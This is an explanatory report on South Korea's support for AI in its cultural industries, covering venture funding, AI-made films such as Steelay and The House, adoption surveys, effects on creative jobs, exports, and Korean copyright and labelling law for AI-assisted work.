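The same companies could easily be eligible for several of these programmes. A business that uses AI to translate K-pop concerts for foreign visitors might qualify for the tourism fund, the Export-Import Bank's venture money and the Value-Up Fund. Money from several public investors can help such a company grow faster, but it could also push up its share price without helping any company that private investors had overlooked.

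South Korea has promised far more money for film. At a summit in France on 7 September, President Lee said that Korea and France would each invest 500 million euros in cinema and other moving images over five years from 2027. The Korea Times' *Korean president announces initiative to invest $581 mil. in cinema with France* (2026) does not specify how much would come from the state. Korea's half is about 790 billion won at that month's exchange rate, or 158 billion a year, which is slightly more than the whole Value-Up Fund.

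So far, the budget covers little of that promise. The ministry's 2027 budget for international film co-production is 16.3 billion won, up from 3 billion in 2026 but only about a tenth of the yearly average Lee's pledge requires. The rest may come from other budget lines, state banks or private investors, or in later years. The initiative is also not mainly about AI. Lee told the summit that AI had made films cheaper to produce but had eliminated jobs and raised copyright concerns.

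### Did AI companies in culture lack money?

Korean venture investors put 13.6 trillion won into companies in 2025, the second-highest total on record, and AI companies received 65 percent of it, up from 46 percent in 2024, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Shin & Kim. That share was worth about 8.8 trillion won. If the Value-Up Fund invested all its money in AI companies over four years, it would add about 0.4 percent a year to that amount.

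The firm gives no figure for content companies, so it is unclear how much of the AI money reached culture. Chipmakers probably received much of it. Two of the four Korean companies that became unicorns (private companies worth more than 1 trillion won) in 2025 design AI chips. Another was Galaxy Corporation, which uses AI in entertainment and which investors valued at more than six times the Value-Up Fund's planned size. Scatter Lab also found a large investor in 2021. These two cases suggest that the most promising AI companies in culture can raise private money, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

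By the same numbers, companies without AI seem to have had a harder time. Together they received about 4.8 trillion won in 2025, but would have received 7.3 trillion if AI's share of the same total had stayed at 46 percent. On this evidence, the case for public money is stronger for a drama producer or music agency that does not use AI than for one that does. The Value-Up Fund's broad rules therefore look more sensible than a limit to AI would have been.

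Ilshin's experience also suggests that investment is scarcer for content than for AI. When the firm was raising its 2024 fund for cultural exports, it extended the deadline twice because a slump in content investment had made private investors hard to find. It closed the fund at 37.5 billion won, eight months after being chosen to manage it.

Some AI companies in culture may still struggle because of their stage of growth. Shin & Kim found that Korean investors favoured very young companies and those close to listing their shares over those in between. A company that has used up its first investment but is years from a listing might want several billion won, while the average Korean venture deal in 2025 was about 1.6 billion. The manager of the AI and IP part could invest 5 billion to 10 billion won in each of these companies, but could also spend the money on companies about to list.

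## What can AI do for Korean music, webtoons, games and film?

AI can do some of the slow, skilled work of production, such as colouring webtoon panels, building game scenery or dubbing a drama into Spanish. A company that raised money from the Value-Up Fund for such work would spend it mainly on software, computing time and people to correct the results. The best-documented Korean examples are films. Several producers have used AI to make films quickly and cheaply since 2025, but the first feature to use it throughout production drew fewer than 10,000 people in its opening week.

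### What the software does and what people still do

A webtoon artist usually draws the outlines of a panel, fills in flat colours, and then adds shading and a background. A colouring model can fill in the flat colours by estimating where each area ends. The artist chooses the colours and corrects mistakes, such as a sleeve coloured as skin or a coat that changes shade between panels. A model can also draw a classroom from a sketch, but the artist has to check that the windows stay in the same place when the classroom reappears. These tools save time on a weekly series, though comics companies that use generative AI use it mainly for management work, according to Asia Business Daily's *One in Five Content Companies Utilizes Generative AI*.

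In music, voice conversion changes the voice in a recording but keeps the melody and timing. A related technique helps singers perform in languages they don't speak. The singer records the foreign lyrics, and the model adjusts the pronunciation to match a native speaker's while keeping the singer's own voice. In 2023, HYBE, the company behind BTS, used this technique, developed by its subsidiary Supertone, to release "Masquerade" in six languages, sung by Lee Hyun under the name MIDNATT. Someone still has to write lyrics that fit the tune in each language, and a native speaker has to judge whether the result sounds natural.

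Film-makers usually start with still images. The director draws a storyboard or describes a shot, one model produces a picture, and another turns it into a few seconds of video. An editor then chooses the usable clips and joins them. In a hybrid film, actors perform in front of a green screen, and generated scenery replaces the screen.

The main difficulty is consistency. A model may give the same character a slightly different face or hairstyle in each shot, so producers throw away a lot of material. For a three-minute flashback in the SBS drama *Agent Kim Reactivated*, a studio generated more than 2,000 shots to get fewer than 300 final cuts, according to *AI Moves from Experiment to Production Line* by the Korea Creative Content Agency (KOCCA).

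In games, a model can turn a drawing or a written description into a three-dimensional object or a surface pattern. An artist then repairs its shape, simplifies it so that the game runs smoothly, and makes it match the game's style. The team behind NC's *Lineage M* cut the time it takes to make a background from two or three weeks to about one, KOCCA reported. Krafton's life simulation *inZOI* gives similar tools to players, who can describe a pattern for a shirt or turn a photograph into a piece of furniture. The game sold a million copies in the week after its early release in March 2025, but it also had detailed graphics and belonged to a popular genre, so it's hard to credit the sales to AI.

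AI can help exports most directly through translation and dubbing. A model can transcribe a drama, translate the dialogue, and read it aloud in a voice like the actor's. A translator still has to fix jokes, names and the Korean forms of address that show who is senior to whom. Staff at the entertainment company CJ ENM told CJ Newsroom that the company uses AI for subtitles, translation and dubbing, but they gave no figures for accuracy or cost.

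### Four Korean productions

CJ ENM made *Cat Biggie*, an animated series about a cat who becomes father to a chick, with six people in five months. It has 30 two-minute episodes, and the characters don't speak, so the team didn't have to animate lip movements or translate dialogue. A typical five-minute 3D animation takes three to four months, according to CJ ENM (2025). At that rate, an hour of animation would take three to four years, or seven to ten times as long as *Cat Biggie*. But the company didn't say how many people work on a typical animation, and simple short episodes may need less work per minute.

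*Run to the West* is a 61-minute fantasy about four people fleeing grim reapers. It combines well-known actors with AI-generated monsters, explosions and collapsing buildings. The team finished it in five months, less than half the usual time for a film with so many effects, according to The Korea Times' *‘Run to the West’ puts AI at the center* (2025). They still needed conventional computer graphics to refine the movement. Co-director Kwon Han-seul said that the AI tools blocked violent images, which is a problem for an action film, and worked poorly when generated creatures had to interact.

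CJ ENM's horror film *The House* took a similar approach. Actors performed on a green-screen stage for four days, and Google's tools supplied the apartment building around them. One actor said seeing the finished backgrounds while performing made acting easier. The 60-minute film cost about $337,000, according to Star-Telegram's *CJ ENM premieres AI-hybrid film as Korea movie industry seeks answers*. It went to the company's streaming service, TVING. Google's account, *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026), calls the film *Apartment*.

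*Steelay*, a 90-minute film about a robot that turns against people, has no on-screen actors. *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films* (Baek, 2026) reports that it took six months to make and cost less than about 1 billion won ($750,000). More than 500 million won went on AI tokens, the units AI companies charge by, according to Money Today's *Made a 90-minute film for less than 10 thousand won* (2026), whose machine-translated headline gets the budget wrong.

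Reports differ on what happened to 13,000 of *Steelay*'s clips. Baek described them as discarded options, while the production company's chief executive told Money Today that the team had edited 13,000 results chosen from tens of thousands. They can't all have been used in full, because 13,000 clips in a 90-minute film would average less than half a second each. They were probably a shortlist from which the editors made the final cut.

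Two other films show how much the work can vary. Webtoon artist Kim Il-dong made *I'm Popo* largely alone in about two months, according to *South Korea's first AI film hits theaters. But is it watchable?* (Moon, 2026). The makers of *Raphael*, a 138-minute science fiction film, spent 14 months refining it cut by cut and used AI to generate even the voices and music, according to *AI movie 'Raphael' impresses visually, lacks fresh plot* (Baek, 2026).

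| Work | Release | Length | Production time | Reported cost | Performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cat Biggie* | July 2025 | 60 minutes in total | 5 months | None given | None, no dialogue |
| *Run to the West* | October 2025 | 61 minutes | 5 months | None given | Actors on screen |
| *The House* | Spring 2026 | 60 minutes | 4-day shoot, plus AI work | $337,000 | Actors on screen |
| *I'm Popo* | May 2026 | 64 minutes | About 2 months | None given | Voice actors |
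| *Steelay* | October 2026 | 90 minutes | 6 months | Under about $750,000 | Voice actors |
| *Raphael* | November 2026 | 138 minutes | 14 months | None given | None |

By these figures, *Steelay* may have cost up to $8,300 per minute, compared with $5,600 for *The House*. Removing the actors did not make the film obviously cheaper, because the producers had to pay for tens of thousands of attempts at generating its images. The comparison is rough, since CJ ENM may have left some of its own staff and technology costs out of its figure.

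### How much money does AI save?

Most estimates of savings come from companies with a reason to make them look large. CJ ENM said *The House* cost at least five times less than a comparable conventional film, which implies a conventional budget of about $1.7 million or more, but it did not name the comparison film. NC reported faster background production with VARCO 3D, a tool from its own AI subsidiary. Neither company has published a test in which two teams made the same scene, one with AI and one without.

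Kang Yoon-sung, the director of *Run to the West*, gave two different figures for how long it takes to make an explosion with AI. He told The Korea Times that a car explosion that would normally take four or five days took one minute. He told Financial News that an explosion took a couple of hours, and that he did not know the exact cost savings. The shorter figure may be only the time the model took to produce a clip, while the longer one may include the work people did to get a usable clip. The longer figure is more useful to an investor, and it is still a large improvement over four or five days.

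Some outside observers expect smaller savings across a whole film. *Lessons from the Box Office Failure of 'Run to the West'* (Jung, 2025), a column by a Financial News editor, cites estimates of 30 to 50 percent when people act and AI handles the effects, but does not explain where the estimates came from. They seem more plausible than a fivefold saving for an ordinary production, because AI can do little to reduce a star's fee or advertising costs.

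Savings should also be largest where effects make up most of the budget. Jeong Chang-ik, who runs CJ ENM's AI studio, said that a scene of a character drinking coffee in a café now costs about the same as one of that character defeating a monster. Makers of monster films therefore stand to gain much more than makers of romantic dramas, who could already afford café scenes.

### How many Korean companies use it?

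KOCCA surveyed 2,513 content businesses and found that 20 percent used generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 12.9 percent in the second half of 2024. DigitalToday reported that the share had reached 32.1 percent by the last quarter of 2025, but did not give a sample size for the later survey.

| Group | First half of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All content businesses | 20.0% | 32.1% |
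| Games | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| Broadcasting and video | 30.8% | Not reported |
| Animation | Not reported | 51.6% |
| Advertising | Not reported | 40.9% |

A company counts as a user even if only one department has tried the software. About a third of the users in the later survey, or roughly 11 percent of all content businesses, had adopted it across the whole company. Some changes are also suspiciously fast. Use in broadcasting and video rose from 3 percent to more than 30 percent within six months, according to Financial News' *K-Content Industry Faces Its Golden Time Next Year* (2025). Use may have grown that quickly, but differences in the sample or in how companies understood the question could explain part of the rise.

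In the first half of 2025, 27.7 percent of companies with no experience of AI said they were willing to adopt it, but by the fourth quarter only 16.6 percent of non-users intended to. The share seems to have fallen because many of the willing companies had started using AI by then, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that opinion turned against it. Willing non-users made up about 22 percent of all companies in the earlier survey. By the later one, another 12 percent of all companies had adopted AI, and about 11 percent were still planning to. If all of those adopted it and no others did, use would level off at about 43 percent.

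Individual workers use AI more than the company figures suggest. Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Become the Alchemist of Content?* reported that 72 percent of game workers and about 37 percent of broadcasting and video workers use it. The difference may arise because large companies, which employ many of the workers, are more likely to use AI, or because some employees use it without their employer's involvement.

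These surveys weaken the case for a fund that pays companies simply to adopt AI, because seven in ten games companies had already adopted it before the Value-Up Fund existed. Any shortage of money is more likely to affect expensive projects, such as building a company's own model or making a long film with tens of thousands of generated clips.

### What happens to artists and actors?

KOCCA concluded from its research in 2025 that AI was changing tasks more than eliminating jobs, with people who could use AI taking over existing roles. An illustrator could still lose work to one of those people. The agency's main survey asked businesses, but many illustrators, animators and voice actors are freelancers. A studio could stop commissioning backgrounds from a freelancer and still truthfully report no layoffs.

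Pay could fall even if the number of jobs stayed the same. Suppose a webtoon studio pays an assistant 100,000 won to colour an episode, and AI then does most of the work, cutting the assistant's time to a quarter. The studio might offer 40,000 won for corrections. The assistant would earn more per hour, but would need two and a half times as many episodes to keep the same income. Whether there would be enough work depends on how many more webtoons readers want. Surveys of AI use don't measure that demand, and neither do general surveys such as Cho (2026), in *S. Korea*, which reported that about seven in ten Korean firms had seen AI replace around 10 percent of tasks.

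The film projects affected different jobs. *The House* kept its actors but needed no location crew or exterior sets. *Steelay* employed voice actors but no on-screen actors, and *Raphael* used neither. Voice actors seem to have been useful partly because generated speech still sounded wrong, so demand for them may fall as the technology improves. *Raphael*, which used generated voices, reached cinemas only about a month after *Steelay*, and Baek found its dialogue smoother than in earlier AI productions.

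Actors also worry about AI copies of themselves. In March 2026, a short AI film called *The Meter Reader* appeared on YouTube, and its lead closely resembled the actress Yeom Hye-ran. Her agency told reporters that nobody had permission to use her likeness, and the film soon disappeared from the site, Moon reported.

Film workers were in trouble before these films came out. Commercial Korean productions had fallen from about 60 a year to about 20 in 2025, according to the culture minister. If AI makes it possible to produce a film that nobody would otherwise have financed, its actors and editors gain work. If the company would have made the film anyway, it saves money largely by paying less to set builders, location crews and effects artists. CJ ENM's executives say they want to support creators rather than replace them, but they have not said how many people a conventional version of *The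 House* would have employed.

### Will audiences watch it?

*Run to the West* did very badly in cinemas. Its producers charged 8,000 won, half the usual price, and planned a second part if the first attracted at least 200,000 people. The film drew fewer than 10,000 in its opening week, so ticket sales were below 80 million won (about $58,000). Jung reported that viewers compared its creatures to YouTube Shorts clips.

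But its failure doesn't clearly show what people think of AI. The story stopped halfway through, which might have put viewers off however the film was made. Cinemas also had a poor year, with admissions down 13.8 percent in 2025. Yet Yeon Sang-ho's *The Ugly* attracted more than a million people that year. It cost around $150,000, less than half as much as *The House*, so a film could be made cheaply without AI and still draw a large audience.

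The cinema market has since recovered. The national film council, KOFIC, counted 57.05 million admissions in the first half of 2026, up 34.2 percent, including 16.91 million for *The King's Warden* (*South Korea's 2026 Box Office Rebound*). Makers of AI films can no longer easily blame poor ticket sales on a weak market. In early November, Baek (2026) wrote in *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* that technical novelty alone had not brought box office success.

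Reviews suggest that the technology is improving faster than the scripts. Moon disliked the plastic-looking, shifting faces in *I'm Popo*, which its director finished about a year before its May 2026 release. In *Steelay*, made with newer tools, Money Today noticed stiff movements and dubbing half a second out of sync with the lips, but found the robot battles as exciting as those in ordinary films. By November, Baek's main complaint about *Raphael* was its familiar plot, which a better model may not do much to fix.

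Some people object to AI however good the work is. In 2023, readers gave low ratings to *The Knight King Who Returned with a God*, a new series on Naver Webtoon, after spotting signs of AI in the drawings. The studio replied that it had used AI only for final touch-ups. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, who valued art less when it carried an AI label, even if they could not tell it from human work. The experiments used art rather than Korean dramas, and viewers may care less about how someone made the background of a horror film than about who painted a picture.

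This could make AI less risky in the parts of a production that audiences don't value as personal work. A fan may not mind a distant mountain in a game being made with AI, yet feel cheated by AI-generated vocals in place of a favourite singer's. Yeon, who released a four-part AI spin-off made in two weeks, thought the generated characters' acting was quite good but doubted that AI could easily replace real actors. He thinks people go to the cinema partly to see particular performers.

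### Would cheaper production increase exports?

If AI cuts the cost of a series or game, Korean companies could increase exports by making more of them, improving their quality or charging foreign buyers less. The main weakness of this argument is that foreign rivals can cut their costs too. The makers of the film *Steelay* used the Chinese video generators Seedance and Kling, as well as Google's Veo. No Korean company was yet offering an AI video generator when the film was first shown in September 2026, according to *15초를 90분으로…100% AI 제작 영화 '스틸레이' 공개* (박, 2026). Game developers around the world will also be able to use Unity 7, a game engine designed for people and AI agents to work together, which is due in early 2027.

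Rivals are already using such tools. Asia Business Daily's *A Film Entirely Created by AI to Hit the Big Screen* described a Chinese film for which AI handled the whole production, and the American company Staircase Studio AI plans to make 30 films over four years for less than $500,000 each. If a Korean film and its foreign competitors all become 40 percent cheaper to make, the Korean film gains no price advantage. It may be harder to sell, because buyers will have more films to choose from.

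Cheap tools don't guarantee a hit for the rivals either. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) contrasts that film's failure with the success in China of an animated film made for $200. When almost anyone can afford good visuals, a strong story or a loyal fan base is worth more.

Foreign companies can also borrow Korean themes. Netflix's animated film about K-pop singers who fight demons topped the box office in August 2025 (Luna and Coyle, 2025, *Netflix finally has a number 1 movie at the box office*). Such a film may increase interest in Korea, but Netflix collects the ticket money.

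Korean producers' knowledge of Korea may give them an advantage. Jeong said most image models had been trained mainly on Western art, and his team had to supply sketches and reference pictures to get an apartment block that viewers in Seoul would recognise. CJ ENM is collecting Korean material to improve its own tools. That could help for a while, but a foreign studio can also give a model photographs of Seoul, and the large AI companies have good reason to make their models better at depicting Korea.

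Dependence on foreign tools also reduces what Korea gains from a sale. The makers of *Steelay* spent more than half their budget on AI tokens, mostly for overseas services. They complained that price rises, updates and licensing changes had disrupted their costs and schedule. If the film earned 500 million won abroad, that would barely match its token bill.

Recent export figures don't suggest that Korean content needed lower production costs. Music exports rose 32.4 percent in 2025, film exports 19.9 percent and character exports 12.8 percent. Games, animation and advertising had the highest reported rates of AI use, but none was among the top three in export growth. One year is too short to rule out a benefit from AI, since a game begun with AI in 2025 may not go on sale until 2027. But Asia Business Daily's *Last Year's Content Industry Revenue Hits 161 Trillion Won* attributed the growth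 in music partly to more concerts abroad, which depend on performers people will pay to see.

The film *Hope* took the opposite approach from the AI features. According to *Is 'Hope's' Break-Even Point a Rubber Band?* (Choi, 2026), it is the most expensive Korean film ever made, with an estimated budget of 50 billion won. *Korean film 'Hope' reaps $5 mil. in 1st week of N. America* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that it earned $4.92 million in its first week there. The same budget could have paid for about 50 films like *Steelay*, and each would have needed to earn nearly $100,000 in its first week in North America to match *Hope*'s total. This doesn't prove *Hope* was a better investment, because its distributor has not disclosed the real budget or the break-even point, and cinemas keep part of the ticket money.

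Doubling film exports would add less money than a 1 percent rise in game exports, so films can't do much for total exports. If AI makes a visible difference to the national figures, it will probably be through games, where studios could use the time it saves to add scenery, characters and regular updates that keep foreign players spending.

Dubbing is another promising use, because AI can make small markets profitable to enter. Suppose a drama would earn 30 million won in a new country, but a good dub costs 50 million, so the producer stays out. If AI cut the cost to 20 million, including a translator's corrections, the producer could enter and make 10 million won. Foreign producers can use AI dubbing too, so Korean companies would face more competition in these markets, but they would at least be selling there.

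Lower costs could also help producers keep the rights to their work. Baek Hyun-jung, CJ ENM's chief AI officer, told Chaban that expensive productions sometimes force studios to give up rights in exchange for financing. For example, a company with 5 billion won that wants to make a 10 billion won series might have to sell the rights to a streaming service to get the rest. If AI reduced the cost by 40 percent, the company would be only 1 billion won short and might raise that without selling the rights. A hit would then bring it income from sequels and merchandise abroad, even if the series sold no better than before.

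## Who owns work made with AI in Korea, and must it be labelled?

In South Korea, people can own the parts of a work that they created themselves, but probably nobody owns the parts that AI generated alone. This matters to a fund that invests in IP, because a licence is worth paying for only if the owner could sue someone for using the work without one. If anyone may copy a character, a toy maker has little reason to pay for it, and the fund may have overpaid for its stake in the company that created the character.

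### What Korean law protects

Korea's Copyright Act protects creative works that express human thoughts or emotions. No statute or court ruling deals explicitly with works made by AI, according to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The Korea Copyright Commission, the state body that registers works, has instead issued guidance that denies protection to anything a model produces mechanically and to output from prompts that show no creative contribution by a person.

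In June 2025, the commission and the culture ministry published two guides, one on registering works made with AI and one on avoiding disputes over them, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Copyright Office Issues AI Guidance* explains. The commission refuses to register output made by AI alone. It may register a work if a person used AI as a tool and contributed something creative, for example by giving the model their own drawing to work from, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Issues First Copyright Guidelines for AI-Generated Content*. The registration covers only the human contribution.

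At a forum in Seoul in November 2026, the Chinese law professor Chen Shaoling argued that revising a prompt many times, or picking the best of the results, should not by itself make someone the author of an image, because the model still determines its colours, shapes and composition. Chen thought that someone who selects generated video scenes and arranges them into a new work has a stronger claim to authorship. Chinese courts do not all agree, and their rulings don't bind Korean courts, but the Korean guidance makes a similar distinction.

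Copyright exists from the moment a person creates a work, so registration is optional and mainly gives the owner evidence to use in a dispute. That evidence is weaker for AI-assisted work because applicants do not yet have to declare that they used AI. The culture ministry plans to make them state which parts involved AI, and to publish a revised guide by early 2027 (이, 2026, *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록…정부, 제도 개선 추진*). Until then, a certificate won't reliably show an investor how much of a work its owner can protect.

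### The film registered as a compilation

The first AI film registered in Korea was *AI Suro's Wife*, directed by Shim Eun-rok. In December 2023 the commission accepted it as a compilation but not as a film, according to Asia Economy's *Whose AI Movie Is It?*. 법제처's English text of the *Copyright Act* defines a compilation as a collection of works, sounds, images or other material. Copyright protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively.

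The registration therefore covered the choice and order of the film's images, but not the generated images themselves. Copying the whole film, or a long sequence in the same order, would probably infringe the copyright, but printing a single frame on a poster probably would not. Shim was also responsible for the screenplay, and a script written by a person has its own copyright, regardless of how the commission classifies the film.

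In slides for a United Nations meeting on intellectual property in April 2025, the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (2025) presented the film as a milestone in copyright registration. The next slide, headed "No human, No Royalty", was about an AI composer called EvoM.

### What the owner of an AI-assisted webtoon could protect

Suppose a writer scripts a webtoon about a detective and has an image model draw it from text descriptions. An editor picks the best pictures, repaints some of the faces, arranges the panels and adds the dialogue. The table applies the commission's approach to each part, though a court could disagree.

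| Part of the webtoon | Who made it | Could the owner stop others copying it? |
|---|---|---|
| Script and dialogue | Writer | Yes |
| Backgrounds | AI | Probably not |
| The detective's original face | AI | Probably not |
| Repainted details | Editor | Yes, if the changes are creative |
| Choice and order of panels | Editor | Yes, if the arrangement is creative |
| A whole episode | All three | Yes, because a copy would include the script and arrangement |

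The weak points matter more for some licences than for others. A studio adapting the webtoon for television mainly needs the story, which the writer created, so the company can sell those rights with some confidence. A manufacturer putting the detective on a mug needs only the face, and a rival could probably print the same generated face without paying if it left out the dialogue. The company might still have a trademark, or a claim under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which can stop one business from exploiting what another has built through substantial investment. Both are less certain than copyright in a drawing by a person.

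The company could avoid much of this problem by having an artist draw the detective before anyone uses the model. It could then claim whatever remained recognisable from that drawing in the finished panels. A few character sheets would cost little compared with the merchandise rights they might protect. Repainting the face after the series has become popular would protect only the new details.

The company could also infringe someone else's rights. The Korea Copyright Commission's *Guide to Preventing Copyright Disputes Related to Generative AI Outputs* applies the usual tests for infringement to AI output: whether the maker had access to the earlier work, and whether the two works are substantially similar. A studio rarely knows which comics its image model was trained on. If its detective closely resembled a famous one, it could face a claim even if none of its staff had read the other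 series.

### A number one song without songwriting royalties

Music is further complicated because a song and its recording carry separate rights. On 29 November 2026, a song whose title means "Have you become the adult you dreamed of?" took first place on a Korean television music show. It came from 머무르 (Meomureu), an AI project by the production team Glorywave. A person wrote the lyrics, and AI generated the melody and the voice. According to a column by 권 (2026), the song won on streaming alone, with no points for album sales, social media or live votes.

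It has earned no songwriting royalties, because it is not registered with the Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects them. The production company still receives streaming income. Korean law gives whoever produces a recording a "neighbouring right", which rewards the investment in making the recording and does not require human creativity.

An investor in such a song would own only part of what a music company normally sells. The producer could stop others from copying the recording, and the lyricist should be able to protect the words. But a rival could probably record the melody with a new singer and different lyrics. That would matter more for a song the owner hoped to license to advertisers for decades than for one with a short life on the charts.

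In August 2026, the music association began to let composers register only the parts of a work to which a person had made a substantial, leading contribution, and it required members to declare their use of AI. It withdrew the rule after 22 days, when the culture ministry asked for a wider public debate, according to 이 (2026) in *AI 노래도 저작권료 받나…음악산업 새 기준 논쟁*. Lawmakers discussed the subject again on 4 December and plan a bill on how much protection AI-assisted work should get.

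The association is withholding about 24 billion won ($17 million) in royalties on 802 songs registered by four rights holders. The main allegation is that they inflated the songs' use in YouTube Shorts, but the association also suspects that AI made some of the music. Analysis firms disagreed about that, and the police dropped their case in June for lack of evidence. Even so, anyone who had invested in the songs would have stopped receiving income from them.

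### When must AI work carry a label?

The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI products or services to disclose that the output comes from AI. This applies to developers and to companies that build services on others' models, including foreign companies with users in Korea. People and businesses that only use the tools are exempt, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

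Most content companies that make films or webtoons with AI therefore seem to have no duty to label them. When CJ ENM made *The House* with Google's tools, Google was the provider and CJ ENM the user. Companies that offer AI directly to the public are in a different position, as Scatter Lab is with its characters on Zeta and Krafton is with the design tools in *inZOI*.

AI-generated images, video and voices that people might mistake for real need a visible or audible label. Webtoons and animation can carry an invisible digital watermark instead, KoreaTechDesk reported. The law also makes an exception for artistic or creative deepfakes, according to Shin & Kim. Providers still have to disclose the use of AI, but can do so without spoiling the work, for example in the credits instead of across the picture.

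Games are harder to fit into these rules because a notice each time an AI character spoke would constantly interrupt play. A speaker quoted in Inven Global's *The AI Basic Act is in Effect* argued that the artistic exception should cover games too. Webtoon creators and platforms also had questions when the law took effect, as Cho reported in *South Korea's New AI Law Raises Questions for Webtoon Creators, Platforms*. An artist may use a colouring tool on every panel without knowing whether its watermark survives editing.

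The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $22,000). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing an inspection and violating a corrective order among the breaches that can lead to one. The science ministry has suspended fines and investigations for at least a year, except in serious cases such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. The grace period will therefore last until at least 22 January 2027.

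Lawmakers may loosen the labelling duty before anyone pays a fine. A bill that Kim Woo-young and 16 other members introduced in July 2026 would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Another, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would make developers add machine-readable marks and leave visible labels to the companies that run the services. The National Assembly had passed neither bill as of August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). A studio worried that audiences value labelled work less is likely to care more about a label's commercial effect than about the fine.

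### The proposal to use works first and pay later

Developers train AI models on copies of books, songs, pictures and video. Copying normally requires the owner's permission, but a developer can claim fair use, an exception that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. No Korean court has yet decided whether AI training qualifies.

On 15 December 2025, the National AI Strategy Committee, the government's highest AI policy body, proposed amending the Copyright Act to remove this uncertainty. The amendment would let developers train on works without asking first and compensate the owners afterwards, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training* reported. The committee wanted the culture ministry to prepare the amendment by mid-2026.

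On 13 January, sixteen groups of creators and rights holders demanded that the committee withdraw the proposal (Lee, *Cultural content groups demand withdrawal of AI action plan*). They argued that it would weaken creators' control over their work (Park, 2026, *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance*). That control affects the price, because a music publisher that can refuse permission may hold out for a better offer. Once its songs are in the model, it can only negotiate how much it is paid.

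At a meeting with the groups two days later, the committee said the principle would not apply to works with clear owners and an established market, such as news, music and video. It was meant for material whose owners are hard to find, such as anonymous online posts. Most of what a K-culture company owns would therefore be excluded. But the committee also wanted fair use to cover training that serves the public interest, such as the science ministry's project to build a Korean AI model, according to Asia Economy's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*. A drama producer could lose more from this public-interest exception than from the principle for works with hard-to-find owners.

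Developers' representatives at the meeting stressed speed and cost. Park Yeonjeong of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association said smaller companies could not realistically seek permission for each work. A start-up that needed 50,000 works and spent 100,000 won on finding and contacting the owner of each would spend 5 billion won before paying any licence fees. In an Asia Economy report, the Inno-Biz Association called for an exception that would help small and medium-sized companies first, because legal risk and start-up costs weigh more heavily on them than on large rivals.

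Rights holders argue that licences can solve this problem without a new exception. The Motion Picture Association, the Korea Drama Production Association and 17 other bodies made that case to the government on 14 May 2026 in a letter, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026). They noted that Australia had rejected such an exception and that Britain no longer preferred one. They also valued the market for AI training data at $2.62 billion in 2024. That figure covers training datasets in general, so it may include a lot of data unrelated to films or songs.

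The developers' argument about cost is convincing for works whose owners nobody can find. It is much weaker for K-pop or television drama, because developers could license thousands of works from a few companies or a collecting society. The committee's narrower version of "use first, pay later" accounts for this difference, but its public-interest exception does not.

### Where the law and the lawsuits stand

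The committee adopted its final plan on 25 February 2026, but the dispute continued. The culture ministry was still studying changes to the Copyright Act in November, well after its mid-year target. *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의* (이, 2026) reports that scholars and officials were also due to discuss giving performers a new right over digital copies of themselves. Such a right could help actors like Yeom Hye-ran, whose likeness appeared in an AI film without permission.

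For now, developers have guidance on fair use that the ministry and the commission published in February, though it does not bind the courts. Asia Economy's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* reports several of its examples. A company infringes copyright if it trains on thousands of purchased songs and then sells a voice-conversion service, because the service harms the music market. But it can analyse purchased films to recognise criminals' movements, even if it makes a profit. By that reasoning, a tool trained on Korean dramas to generate new ones would probably need a licence.

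The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 for training its AI on their news without permission, and the first ruling should come on 4 February 2027. Arguments ended on 1 December 2026, with the broadcasters putting their losses at 41 billion to 47.7 billion won ($30 million to $34 million), according to 이 (2026), in *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고*. They based this partly on what the news had cost to produce, which is a questionable measure because they could still show and sell the same news after Naver had used it.

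Naver argues that its content-sharing contracts with the broadcasters allowed the training and that the training was fair use in any case, as Yoo (2026) reported in *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims*. If the court accepts the contract argument, it may not need to decide on fair use, and other companies would learn little. A ruling on fair use would be more useful to them, though news differs from drama and music, and the losing side can appeal. The broadcasters also sued OpenAI in February 2026, seeking damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement (MLex, *OpenAI sued in South Korea by top TV broadcasters*, 2026).

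An American settlement gives a rough idea of what copyright owners might receive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before legal costs. According to 천's *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* (2026), they include 21 books by Korean writers, among them the Nobel laureate Han Kang. But Anthropic paid because it had downloaded pirated copies. The court had found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, so the settlement does not set a price for training itself.

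The government is also trying to make licences easier to buy. On 26 November it presented two draft standard contracts for AI training, one for licensing works and one for transferring copyright, and planned to issue final versions by the end of the year (이, 2026, *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최*). In its January plan, it had promised the contracts by the third quarter. A database of owners and licensing terms is due by the end of 2026, starting with text and music.

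### Content companies on both sides

Many companies in this dispute own material that AI developers want and also use models trained on such material. SBS is suing Naver over AI training, but the SBS drama *Agent Kim Reactivated* includes a flashback made with AI. Naver is defending its use of other companies' news, but its webtoon business depends on being able to stop people from copying comics. The film and music bodies that signed the May letter also wrote that their industries embrace AI tools.

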